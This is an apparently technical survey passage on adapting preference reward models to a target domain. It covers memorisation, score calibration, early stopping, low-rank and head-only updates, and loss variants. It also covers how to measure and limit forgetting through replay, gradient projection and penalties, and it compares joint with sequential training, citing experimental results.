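Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured which pairs a reward model memorises. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 random subsets of the same data, with each pair in 20 of them. For each pair, they compared the probability that the model gave to the human choice with and without that pair in training. A large difference means that the model had memorised the pair and could not have predicted the choice as well from the other pairs.

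Verhoeven and colleagues found that the model memorised many easy pairs, in which people had liked one answer far more than the other. This is unexpected if hard pairs have the most influence on training. The model scored the easy pairs very confidently after training on them, but not similar pairs it had not seen. The researchers think it lowers its total loss by widening the gaps between answers' scores where that is safe. In PRISM, one of their two data sets, the training loss used the strength of each preference, which could produce part of this pattern. But the pattern also appeared in the other set, where the model never received the strengths directly.

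The model had also learned patterns that came from how the data was collected. In PRISM, where answers came from 21 language models, it learned which models' styles people tended to prefer. In the other set, it memorised preferences from one group of users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. A small target set can easily contain similar patterns, for example if one annotator labelled most of the tax questions. A random split hides the problem because it puts that annotator's pairs on both sides. Verhoeven and colleagues kept each user's pairs together when they divided the data. A team with few annotators should do the same, and should also keep all pairs with the same prompt on one side of the split.

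### What wide gaps do to the scores

If all score gaps grow by the same factor, best-of-n selection doesn't change, because the ranking stays the same. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the initial policy is affected, because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty. A developer who replaces a general reward model with an overconfident adapted one can therefore weaken the penalty without changing its setting. Some methods avoid this, including the one used in WorldPM, which divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group and so cancels any common factor.

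Scores can drift a long way. The final model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.65, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one. Overfitting can't account for the whole range, because part of it comes from a last step that exaggerated the weight changes made in training. Still, the example shows why a threshold such as "accept any answer above zero" should be checked on the adapted model before it is used.

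If the gaps are uniformly too wide, the developer can correct them by dividing all scores by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out pairs. In the example above, dividing by 2.9 turns gaps of 4 into gaps of 1.39 and brings the held-out loss back to 0.50. But if the model has widened the gaps mostly on easy pairs, as Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest, one constant cannot correct both the easy and the hard pairs.

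A reward model can adapt to a target domain without becoming overconfident. Askell and colleagues trained models on Stack Exchange, then for one pass over the target pairs, and tested them on held-out summaries. The predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies very well in all but the smallest model.

### When to stop

The one-weight model from the previous section shows what early stopping does. Suppose each training step moves the weight a fraction η of the remaining distance towards the value that fits the target pairs best. After t steps, the share of the general model's weight that survives is

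λ = (1 − η)^t

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, three steps leave λ at 0.73, close to the value of 0.71 that minimised the expected error with 10 target pairs. With 25 pairs the best stopping point is after about 7 steps, and with 1,000 pairs it is after about 35. Halving η roughly doubles these step counts.

With 10 pairs, stopping at any point up to the eighth step improves on the unadapted model, which has an expected error of 0.040. After 20 steps the expected error is 0.078, almost twice that of the unadapted model. A developer with very few pairs therefore risks much less by stopping too soon than by stopping too late.

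A real network has billions of weights, which change at different speeds. Training quickly changes how the model scores a feature of the answers when the target pairs give strong, consistent evidence about it. If each step covers 10% of the remaining distance for one such feature, it covers only 1% for a feature with a tenth of the influence on the loss. After 35 steps, the general model's share is down to about 3% for the first feature but still 70% for the second. Early stopping therefore fits the model to the target pairs where their evidence is clear and leaves most of the rest as it was in the general model.

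The developer saves a version of the model every few training steps, measures each version's loss and accuracy on held-out target pairs, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The comparison should include the unadapted model, since it may have the lowest loss. If the held-out loss rises while accuracy stays level, the model has mostly become overconfident, and rescaling the scores may be enough. If accuracy falls as well, the developer has to go back to an earlier version.

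Held-out pairs used to choose among versions of a model can't also provide the final test result. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues saved a version every ten steps during a run of about 53 steps. They tested the last version and the three with the lowest held-out loss on RewardBench, then reported the highest RewardBench score. Because they also tried three learning rates, each published score is the best of up to twelve attempts on the same test and is probably a little too high.

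A small held-out set also makes the choice noisy. Their set had 352 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about four points at 80% accuracy. Comparisons between versions are more precise because they use the same pairs, but a one-point difference is still only three or four pairs. A team with only a few hundred pairs in total can use cross-validation. The team splits the pairs into ten parts, trains ten times with a different part held out each time, and finds the number of steps with the lowest average held-out loss. It then trains on all the pairs for that many steps. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses ten-fold cross-validation in this way to choose the number of updates for a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, after finding that too many updates made predictions worse. Its data are classic comparisons between a fixed list of items, where ten repetitions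 take almost no compute. For a large reward model, ten repetitions are practical only because the target set is small.

The right number of training steps depends on the rest of the training setup. *HAF-RM* (2024) describes training a network as a reward model and a policy at the same time. Even with a policy-loss weight of only 0.1, the model reached the same reward loss in a fraction of the time, but it also began to overfit sooner. Anyone who adds a second loss should therefore look for the stopping point again.

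A policy may still be able to exploit the reward model with the lowest held-out loss. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares several small reward models trained in the same way for five passes. The model with the highest held-out loss held up well when best-of-n selected ever more extreme answers, while some with lower losses did not. The differences in loss were small, so the result is not evidence against early stopping, but it is a reason not to choose between two finished models because one has a loss of 0.50 and the other 0.51.

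### Which weights to update

Adaptation can change every weight, only the reward head, or something in between. Low-rank updates are the usual compromise. They keep each large weight matrix fixed and add a correction that is the product of two much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. Verhoeven and colleagues used low-rank updates throughout, and their models still memorised most of the training pairs.

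Training only the head takes the least compute, because the hidden states never change and the developer can compute them once. A head with 4,096 weights can usually rank 500 training pairs perfectly even if the labels are random, so it still needs early stopping. The larger risk is that the hidden states lack the information the head needs.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared several of these choices on a 2-billion-parameter language model. They trained on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs and tested on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two outside tests: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with 40,000 training pairs, then with 400,000.

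| Training | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 63.9 / 63.8 | 68.6 / 66.4 | 68.2 / 69.5 |
| All weights | 68.8 / 72.1 | 70.3 / 73.4 | 69.1 / 71.2 |
| All weights, three models combined | 69.9 / 72.8 | 72.2 / 76.8 | 71.1 / 73.7 |
| All weights, with a text loss | 71.5 / 73.2 | 78.7 / 79.8 | 73.0 / 73.4 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the head-only model on the collection it was trained on, so it was limited by the hidden states rather than the number of pairs. But those hidden states came from a language model. Preference training has already changed a general reward model's hidden states to reflect preferences, so a new head on top of them might do much better. Training one on a few hundred target pairs takes little compute, which makes it a reasonable experiment to run before anything larger.

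The text loss in the last row works much like the language-modelling loss that Askell and colleagues used in both stages. Yang and colleagues arrived at it differently, by looking for a reward model that stays reliable when a policy is trained to score highly on it. The gain on the same collection was 2.7 points with 40,000 pairs but only 1.1 points with 400,000. Label smoothing, which penalises overconfident predictions, gave no consistent improvement. That fits the earlier example, in which narrower gaps lowered the loss without correcting any rankings.

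Giving the text loss too much weight can reduce accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 during adaptation barely changed average accuracy on their simulated domains (82.9% instead of 83.1%), but a weight of 1 clearly reduced accuracy in the business domain. Askell and colleagues used a weight of 1 without reporting such a problem. The two weights of 1 may not be comparable, because Cheng and colleagues' formula sums the loss over all the tokens in a text, which makes the term far larger than an average would. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the loss helped mainly by limiting forgetting.

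Yang and colleagues designed their method to address a problem with new heads, which *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) describes for image classifiers. While a randomly initialised head is still learning, its errors also change the layers below it and damage features that were already good. Across ten data sets, on images similar to the training images, training all the weights gave 2% higher accuracy than training only the head, but on images from a different source it gave 7% lower accuracy. Training the head first and then all the weights beat full training by 1% on the similar images and 10% on those from a different source.

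A two-stage reward model begins adaptation with a trained head, provided the developer keeps the one from the first stage. Replacing it with a new head would bring the problem back. The trained head may also explain part of the two-stage model's advantage over target-only training, which starts with an untrained head. A fairer baseline would fit the head alone on the target pairs before updating the rest of the model. If that closes most of the gap, the broad preferences themselves contributed less than they seemed to.

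A reasonable first attempt at adaptation is to update all the weights at a low learning rate with early stopping, or to use low-rank updates if memory is short. The experiments above that compared full training with head-only training did not start from a general reward model, so the developer should also train only the head and compare the two approaches on held-out target pairs.

### Changing the loss between stages

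Target data sometimes comes as ratings instead of pairs, for example when doctors mark each answer from 0 to 4. A model can learn from ratings by regression, which minimises the squared difference between its score and the rating. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues combined regression with training on pairs. They used the HelpSteer2 answers, which annotators had already rated for helpfulness, and added labels for which of the two answers to each prompt was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better).

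They also tried two losses that use the strength of a preference. The margin version of the Bradley–Terry loss becomes small only once the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by more than 1, 2 or 3, depending on that strength. The scaled version multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if the clearer pairs appeared more often in the data. The table gives RewardBench scores.

| Second-stage loss | From the language model | After regression on ratings |
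|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Only the scaled loss improved on regression alone, and its gain of 0.7 points is small for scores picked from several attempts on the same test. The scaled loss has a plausible advantage on small sets because it gives less weight to slight preferences, where people make more mistakes. The margin loss pushes gaps wider, even in pairs the model already ranks correctly. For a correctly ranked "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary loss.

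The new labels seem to matter more than the sequence. When the team turned the old ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. Both stages used the same prompts and answers, so the experiment changed the training objective but not the domain. It is not evidence that a model trained on broad preferences will adapt well to law or medicine.

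Reversing the order, so that Bradley–Terry training came before regression, lowered the score to 92.2. After Bradley–Terry training, the model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the regression targets ranged from 0 to 4, so the initial losses were enormous. A team that has a general reward model and a target set of ratings would run into the same problem. It can fit a multiplier and an offset to put the old scores on the rating scale before starting regression. Or it can collect direct comparisons in the target domain and keep the Bradley–Terry loss, which the starting offset doesn't affect.

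## Measuring and limiting forgetting

Stopping adaptation at the lowest held-out target loss protects a reward model's accuracy only in the target domain. The loss is computed only on target pairs, so training can change how the model scores any other kind of answer without raising the loss.

Suppose a general reward model gives 2 points for correctness and 0 for brevity. The target domain is a support chat whose users like short answers, and both answers in every target pair are correct. Adaptation raises the value of brevity to 3 points, and accuracy on target pairs rises from 50% to 100%. On other prompts, a short wrong answer now scores 3 and a long correct one scores 2. The model still gives 2 points for correctness, but brevity outweighs it. In a neural network, adaptation can also damage the features that detect correctness, because old and new judgements depend on the same weights.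 An outweighed judgement is easier to recover than a damaged one, but both make the policy trained on the reward model worse.

### A test for forgetting

To detect forgetting, a developer scores the same broad preference pairs with the general model and the adapted one. The developer should keep these pairs out of both training sets and sort them into categories such as safety, factual correctness, code and ordinary chat, because a loss in one category may not change the overall average. With five categories of equal size, a 20-point fall in accuracy on safety and a 5-point rise in each of the others leave the average unchanged.

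One test per category may be too few. After Wang and colleagues adapted their 72-billion-parameter model to the RLHFlow pairs, it scored 92.0% on RewardBench's safety part but only 60.0% on RMB's harmlessness part. The version adapted to HelpSteer2 scored 93.5% and 70.3%, respectively. On RewardBench alone, the two versions would look about equally safe.

Comparing accuracy before and after adaptation also hides changes that cancel out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. The same count works for preference pairs. If 60 pairs out of 1,000 went from right to wrong and 40 went the other way, accuracy fell by only 2 points, but the ranking changed on 100 pairs. If both directions were equally likely, the two counts would typically differ by about √100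 = 10. The difference here is 20, twice that, so the drop in accuracy is probably real, though the evidence is not strong.

The paper also subtracts the changes that lucky guesses would produce, assuming that a model's guesses before and after training are independent. That assumption fits reward models badly because an adapted model starts from the general model's weights and inherits many of its near-ties. The correction would probably subtract too much and make forgetting look smaller than it is, so raw counts are safer.

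Target-only training provides a useful reference point, because a target-only model has never learned the broad preferences:

share kept = (adapted − target-only) / (general − target-only)

Each term is accuracy on the same broad pairs. A share of 1 means that the adapted model scores as well as the general model, and a share of 0 means that it scores no better than the target-only model. The share is unstable when the general and target-only models score about the same.

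Margins, the score gaps between paired responses, can shrink before any rankings change. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes language models trained by direct preference optimisation on one kind of preference and then on another. When the models were trained on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, the average margin on harmlessness pairs fell from 0.925 to 0.707. Accuracy on the earlier preference stayed above the neutral baseline in both orders of training, at 61.4% and 55.4%, so the forgetting was partial. Adaptation often widens all the margins, so a developer has to rescale the scores before comparing the margins of two reward models.

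### Losses in published reward models

Before adaptation, Wang and colleagues' reward models scored around 90% on two of the adversarial tests, the chat part of RM-Bench and OffsetBias. The table gives the percentage scores after adaptation, first with style control and then without it.

| Model and target pairs | RM-Bench chat | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, HelpSteer2 | 82.17 / 65.12 | 86.60 / 82.40 |
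| 7B, UltraFeedback | 81.01 / 66.67 | 82.94 / 78.17 |
| 7B, RLHFlow | 82.56 / 66.67 | 85.69 / 80.50 |
| 72B, HelpSteer2 | 82.17 / 75.97 | 89.76 / 85.79 |
| 72B, UltraFeedback | 79.46 / 70.54 | 88.05 / 85.86 |
| 72B, RLHFlow | 84.50 / 75.58 | 87.47 / 81.90 |

Every score is below the starting 90%, but that figure is rounded, so differences of a point or less are not meaningful. The losses on RM-Bench are substantial even with style control. Part of the remaining loss in the raw scores occurs because length and formatting outweigh correctness. Correcting for them raises the large UltraFeedback model's score from 70.5% to 79.5%, so the model can still detect many of the errors it misses under raw scoring.

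The same 7,000 pairs affected scores on the two tests very differently. With style control, the large model trained on HelpSteer2 alone scores 81.0% on RM-Bench's chat part, so the adapted model kept only about an eighth of the first stage's advantage. On OffsetBias, where the target-only model scores 83.1%, the adapted model kept nearly all of that advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that training disrupts simple features more easily, and that the adapted model ends up close to a model trained on the target set alone. This may explain the RM-Bench result, but it doesn't explain why the adapted model kept so much more of the advantage on OffsetBias.

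Cheng and colleagues measured forgetting on four broad test sets. Two contain Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, on which they had trained the general model. The third, WebGPT, contains human comparisons of answers to questions. The fourth, GPT-4-LLM, contains answers from three language models, with quality scores from GPT-4. They adapted the model to the four simulated professions and to a fifth target, in which the original Alpaca answer is preferred to all four of ChatGPT's role-played answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

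| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.0 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 90.8 |
| Adapted to a profession (average of four) | 71.3 | 72.6 | 60.7 | 85.4 |
| Adapted to original Alpaca answers | 68.2 | 73.3 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Trained only on original Alpaca answers | 46.7 | 53.0 | 38.3 | 26.1 |

Adapting to a profession caused little forgetting. After adapting to the original answers, the model scored 92.1% on the target but kept only 11% of the first stage's advantage on GPT-4-LLM. It kept 82% of the advantage on helpfulness and all of it on harmlessness, so a developer who tested only those two would have missed the loss on GPT-4-LLM.

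An accuracy of 33% is also well below the 50% of random guessing, so the model had learned the opposite preference. The original Alpaca answers came from GPT-3, an older model. Adaptation probably taught the reward model to prefer answers in that style, while GPT-4 usually gave higher scores to the more polished answers of newer models.

With very few preferences, forgetting can make a reward model useless. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models for robots. Such a model assigns a reward to each combination of situation and action, and the sum of these rewards over a short clip of movement corresponds to an answer's score. The model is trained on pairs of clips with the Bradley–Terry loss.

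In one simulation, a robot arm could already close a drawer, and researchers adapted the arm's reward model to 200 synthetic preferences for closing the drawer from the right. After ordinary training of all the weights, the reward model still assigned high rewards only to a narrow range of situations and actions. A policy trained on this reward prioritized avoiding the left side of the drawer over closing it. For example, it might push against the table from the right. The 200 preferences compared ways of closing a drawer and contained little information about why a closed drawer is better than an open one.

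The team saw the same failure on real robots. A four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person received 100 preferences for staying on one particular side. After ordinary adaptation, it reached its goal in 2 of 20 trials. After a robot arm was adapted to close a drawer slowly, it pushed the drawer in by an average of 0.05 centimetres.

### Which losses matter

If a reward model only ranks legal answers, it doesn't matter if it gets worse at judging poems. It still needs to judge safety well, because harmful requests can turn up in any domain and a single bad answer can do a lot of harm. Developers should therefore set a minimum accuracy on safety pairs, and not accept a lower one in exchange for gains elsewhere. Factual correctness also matters in nearly every domain, including those whose target pairs seldom test it.

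Broad accuracy matters more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n selection from a few ordinary answers, even when every prompt comes from the target domain. The policy may write answers unlike any in the target pairs, such as confident nonsense in the right format, and the reward model has to judge them using what it learned in broad pre-training. The drops in accuracy on adversarial tests are therefore a concern for reinforcement learning.

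If the prompts come from several domains, the developer can weight the accuracy in each domain by how often it occurs. If adaptation raises accuracy by 8 points in the target domain and lowers it by 20 points elsewhere, average accuracy improves only when the target domain makes up more than 71% of the prompts. Below that share, the developer would do better to use the adapted model only in its own domain and keep the general model for the other prompts.

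Adaptation should remove some of the reward model's earlier judgements. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that a measure of forgetting must distinguish lost information from a justified change of belief. Accuracy on broad preference pairs does not separate the two. For example, the general reward model that Coman and colleagues tested almost always scored a guess above a refusal when the documents lacked the answer. Adaptation should reverse this ranking, but a broad test set that rewards guessing would then count the improvement as forgetting.

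To distinguish forgetting from a real difference in preferences, a team can take the broad pairs that the model ranked correctly before adaptation but incorrectly afterward, and show them to target-domain annotators without the original labels. If the annotators mostly agree with the adapted model, preferences in the target domain differ and the broad labels don't apply there. If they agree with the original labels, the model has lost something useful. The reversal on GPT-4-LLM would be partly legitimate for users who preferred the older answers, but a rule produced the labels in that experiment, so there were no target annotators to consult.

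### Remedies that work without the broad pairs

Many teams adapt a reward model whose training data they cannot see. The easiest way for them to limit forgetting is to compare the checkpoints they saved for early stopping. If the target loss is nearly flat between steps 30 and 50, the step-30 checkpoint has probably forgotten less, and the team can check this quickly by running both checkpoints on the broad test pairs. The team should then use new broad pairs for the final measurement.

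Forgetting also depends on the choice of general model. Cheng and colleagues trained a second general model on all their broad data, adding the WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM training pairs to the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Adapting this model to a profession lowered its GPT-4-LLM accuracy by 0.3 points on average, compared with 5.4 points for the first general model. After adaptation to the original Alpaca answers, it scored 78.5% on GPT-4-LLM, compared with 33.1% for the first. However, using the second model lowered target accuracy by almost a point, as mentioned earlier.

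The protection was uneven, however. On WebGPT, both general models fell by an average of 3.4 points after adapting to a profession. The second model dropped from 71.3% to 43.9% on that test when it adapted to the original Alpaca answers, even though its first stage had included WebGPT pairs. More broad data is therefore a good reason to choose one downloaded model over another, but it does not replace testing the adapted model.

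How much a reward model forgets also depends on the language model it is built on. General reward models built on Alpaca-7B lost 3.3 points of helpfulness accuracy when adapted to a profession, about twice as much as those built on LLaMA-7B. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had already overfitted to the GPT-3 answers in its training data.

Their other remedy was the language-modelling loss during adaptation, which needs only the target pairs. From the accuracy curves during training, they conclude that a weight of 0.1 preserves general ability. These are the final scores, averaged over the four professions:

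| Weight of the language-modelling loss | Target | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 60.7 | 85.4 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 78.9 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 61.6 | 84.8 |

By the end of training, a weight of 0.1 had made almost no difference to the results. A weight of 1 raised accuracy on helpfulness and WebGPT by less than a point but lowered target accuracy by four points. Using the extra loss in the first stage instead seems to have worsened forgetting on GPT-4-LLM, where accuracy fell by 18 points during adaptation with a weight of 1. Cheng and colleagues think that training the model to predict the text of the helpfulness and harmlessness answers had moved it away from the kind of text in GPT-4-LLM. Trying a small language-modelling loss would do little harm, but the evidence that it limits forgetting is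 weak.

Low-rank updates have better support, at least in robotics. Marta and colleagues applied them to each hidden layer of the reward model. Each update starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same rewards as the original. The table compares this method with training all the weights, either on the new preferences alone or on the new preferences and the original data together, which is a form of replay. Each cell shows the return on the original task, then the return for the new style. Higher is better for both.

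| Task and number of new preferences | Low-rank | All weights with replay | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer, 200 | 3576 / −94 | 2432 / −29 | 2971 / −18 |
| Close a drawer, 400 | 4622 / −3.9 | 3663 / −3.0 | 3412 / −10.7 |
| Press a button, 200 | 1044 / −13 | 1035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Walk on two legs, 50 | 482 / 633 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |

In all six simulated tasks, at both preference counts tested, low-rank updates preserved performance on the original task better than training all the weights did, though sometimes by adapting less. With 200 preferences for the drawer task, the low-rank model had the better return on the original task but by far the worst on style. With 400, it did better than training all the weights on both. Each result is an average of five runs that varied a lot, so individual results are weak evidence.

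On the real four-legged robot, the low-rank version reached its goal in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for ordinary training. SURF, a competing method, uses the reward model's confident predictions to label extra comparisons. It reached the goal in 15 trials but nearly hit the person in 8, compared with 2 for the low-rank version.

Marta and colleagues also measured how far each adapted reward function for the drawer had moved from the original, ignoring differences that would not change the best policy. The distance was 0.216 for low-rank updates, 0.311 with replay and 0.327 for ordinary training. This distance can't distinguish forgetting from learning, since a model that had learned nothing would get the best possible score of zero.

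These reward networks have three hidden layers of 256 units, so the results may not carry over to language models with billions of weights. Marta and colleagues expect the method to fall short when adaptation requires large changes. Regardless of these results, a developer who stores the low-rank correction separately can restore the general model exactly by leaving the correction out. One copy of the large network can then serve both the target domain and everything else, provided the system can identify which prompts belong to the target domain. Model merging, which averages the weights of the general and adapted models, also works without broad pairs.

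Another option is to penalise the adapted model for leaving the general model's scores. Before adaptation, the general model scores pairs of answers to a varied set of prompts. Training then adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss on target pairs + μ × average of (new gap − old gap)²

A gap is the difference between the scores of two answers to one of these prompts. If the general model scored two answers 1.5 points apart and the adapted model scores them 0.5 points apart, that pair adds 1 × μ before averaging. The penalty requires prompts and answers but no human labels, so a team without the broad pairs can generate its own prompts and answers.

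The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar idea for language models, called synthetic replay. The unmodified model writes examples of the abilities that the developers want to preserve, and the developers mix those examples into later training. They can steer the generation towards particular abilities, such as chat or reasoning. For a reward model, a developer could concentrate on the categories in which the forgetting test found losses. But the penalty preserves the general model's mistakes as well as its good judgements, so the prompts should exclude any kind of pair on which the target preferences differ from the general model's.

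A penalty on the weights is simpler:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss on target pairs + μ × sum of importance × (new weight − old weight)²

A penalty on changes to the weights needs no extra data if it treats every weight as equally important, and it then works much like early stopping. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, penalizes changes more heavily for weights that mattered more for the earlier task. The developer has to estimate each weight's importance from broad data, but only once. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Marta and colleagues tested a penalty on scores or weights, so a developer who tries one should compare it with adaptation without a penalty, stopped at the same accuracy on the target domain.

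Studies of policies provide some indirect evidence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared policies trained by reinforcement learning with policies trained to imitate given answers. The policies trained by reinforcement learning forgot less at equal performance on the new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting policy, measured on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that policies trained by reinforcement learning do forget on a benchmark of multimodal reasoning, and argues that the relevant divergence is the one measured on data from the old tasks.

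Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage in limiting forgetting to training on the policy's own answers. Reward models don't generate answers, so this result gives no reason to expect that any method of training them will avoid forgetting by itself.

### Remedies that use the broad pairs

Replay needs only a change to the training data. Adding 778 broad pairs to 7,000 target pairs makes replayed pairs 10% of the data and lengthens training by about 11%. A batch of 128 would then contain roughly 13 broad pairs. If training lasts more than one pass, the developer can draw new broad pairs for each pass so that the model doesn't memorise the same few hundred.

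Replay barely hinders adaptation where broad and target preferences agree or concern different things. It hinders adaptation more where they conflict, because contradictory labels limit how confident the model can become. The conflict becomes serious when replay makes up a large share of the training data, so the developer should remove broad pairs that contradict the target preferences before mixing them in.

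The robot experiments are the most direct test of replay on a reward model. Adding the original data to ordinary training preserved more of the original task in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and in 8 of them it also improved the new style. So replay did not usually slow adaptation, perhaps because a policy must still be able to press the button before it can press it in the preferred way. Low-rank updates preserved more of the original task than replay in 11 comparisons, but replay produced the better style in 7. Marta and colleagues did not try combining the two, which would be an obvious experiment.

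*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar evidence from chatbots in production. Each time a new batch of preferences arrived, developers retrained their reward models on the new and existing data together. Each new version scored higher on the latest batch, and its scores on earlier batches stayed stable or rose slightly. The developers did not train a version on the latest batch alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much the older data contributed.

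Training on the data from every round takes a lot of compute after many rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes options that need less compute for teams that retrain repeatedly, including training only on the latest round or on a fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds. The first option includes no earlier data to protect against forgetting. The second limits compute, but each round's share shrinks as new ones arrive, and a small category such as safety can almost vanish unless the developer samples it separately.

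Gradient projection uses the old pairs to restrict the direction of each training step. *HPSv3++* (2026) applies it to a reward model for images that had learned from pictures by older generators and had to adapt to those of a newer one. At every step, training computes one gradient from a batch of new pairs and another from a batch of old pairs. If the two point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their dot product is positive, the step uses the new gradient unchanged. Otherwise it first removes the conflicting part:

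projected gradient = new gradient − (new · old / old · old) × old gradient

For example, a model with two weights might have a new gradient of (1, −2) and an old gradient of (0, 1). The gradients conflict because their dot product, 1 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2, is negative. The old gradient's dot product with itself is 1, so the projected gradient is (1, −2) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), and the step changes only the first weight.

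Training moves the weights against the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the original step would lower the loss on the new batch by about 0.05 and raise the loss on the old batch by about 0.02. The projected step leaves the old loss unchanged, to a first approximation, but lowers the new loss by only 0.01, about a fifth as much as the original step.

The guarantee covers only very small steps and only the old pairs in the current batch. In HPSv3++, that batch held two pairs per processor, so the old gradient was a noisy estimate of the gradient over all 285,000 old pairs. The paper calls the extra computation negligible, but every step needs another forward and backward pass, and the old data must remain available throughout training. The table shows percent accuracy on the old pairs and on two kinds of new pairs, one testing how an image looks and the other how well it follows its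 prompt.

| Reward model | Old pairs | New pairs, look | New pairs, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After adaptation with projection | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After a further training stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

Adaptation with projection raised accuracy on the new pairs by 7.5 and 12.4 points and lowered it on the old ones by 1.1 points. That is a good result, but the experiment has no run without projection, and a single pass of ordinary training at the same low learning rate of 0.0000005 might also have lost only a point or two. The jump to 86.7% came from a different method, which uses unlabelled images from several generators. That stage also penalises large changes in the spread of scores within a group of images, but a model can keep the same spread while reversing every ranking.

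Projection needs the same broad preference pairs as replay and about as much extra computation for a batch of the same size. A fair test would start from one general reward model and compare ordinary adaptation, replay and projection at equal target accuracy. Until someone runs that test, replay is the better first choice for a team that has the broad pairs, because it needs no change to the training algorithm and the robot experiments compared runs with and without it.

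## Joint training and other ways to combine broad and target preferences

Replay mixes some broad pairs into adaptation. Joint training goes further and drops the separate first stage. In the one-weight model, joint training and early-stopped adaptation can reach exactly the same result.

### One run or two

Suppose the broad data as a whole counts for as much as m target pairs. A joint fit then looks for the weight w that minimises

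n × (w − target estimate)² + m × (w − general weight)²

Here the target estimate is the weight that the n target pairs would give on their own. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = m/(n + m) × general weight + n/(n + m) × target estimate

This is the formula for the adapted weight, with λ = m/(n + m). With 10 target pairs and m = 25, λ is 0.71. Three steps of adaptation at a learning rate of 0.1 give about the same λ. A developer can match any other stopping point by changing m.

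The best m in this model is σ²/δ², or 25 in the running example, regardless of the number of target pairs. The best number of adaptation steps rises from about 3 to about 35 as the target set grows from 10 pairs to 1,000. A team that keeps collecting labels could therefore keep the same m, but if it used adaptation it would have to find a new stopping point each time. The team would still have to choose m, because adding 7,000 target pairs to 15 million broad ones without weighting them sets m to 15 million and λ to 0.9995, which would give almost the same result as the general model.

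Any practical difference between joint training and early stopping must come from what the one-weight model leaves out. One omission, which favours joint training, is that a network has many weights and the broad data may provide more evidence about some than others. Joint training holds a weight in place more strongly when the broad data provides more evidence about it, whereas early stopping depends only on the target data. Suppose the target pairs provide equal evidence about two weights, while the broad data provides four times as much as the target pairs about weight A and a quarter as much about weight B. Joint training keeps 80% of A's general value and 20% of B's. Early stopping keeps the same share of both, so it loses more of what the broad data had established about A. Elastic weight consolidation is meant to give the same protection without the broad pairs.

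Sequential training has an advantage over joint training when the target set is much smaller than the broad set. For 7,000 target pairs to make up 10% of a mixture with 15 million broad pairs, each target pair has to appear about 238 times. In the one-weight model, this is the same as showing each pair once with a weight of 238, but a network would probably memorise the pairs long before the run ended. The team could multiply the loss on each target pair by 238 instead, but then a few wrong labels could throw the training off. Or it could cut the broad set to 63,000 pairs and lose most of the benefit of having 15 million. Sequential training avoids this choice because the model finishes with the broad pairs before it sees any target pairs.

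Tuning the two-stage sequence also takes much less computation than tuning joint training. Trying five stopping points takes one short run with five saved checkpoints, while trying five mixture ratios takes five full runs. Driss and colleagues avoid the search by learning a weight for every broad pair, but that takes a lot of computation too. In a comparison with a fixed budget, the sequence may win simply because its developers were able to tune it better.

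### Published comparisons

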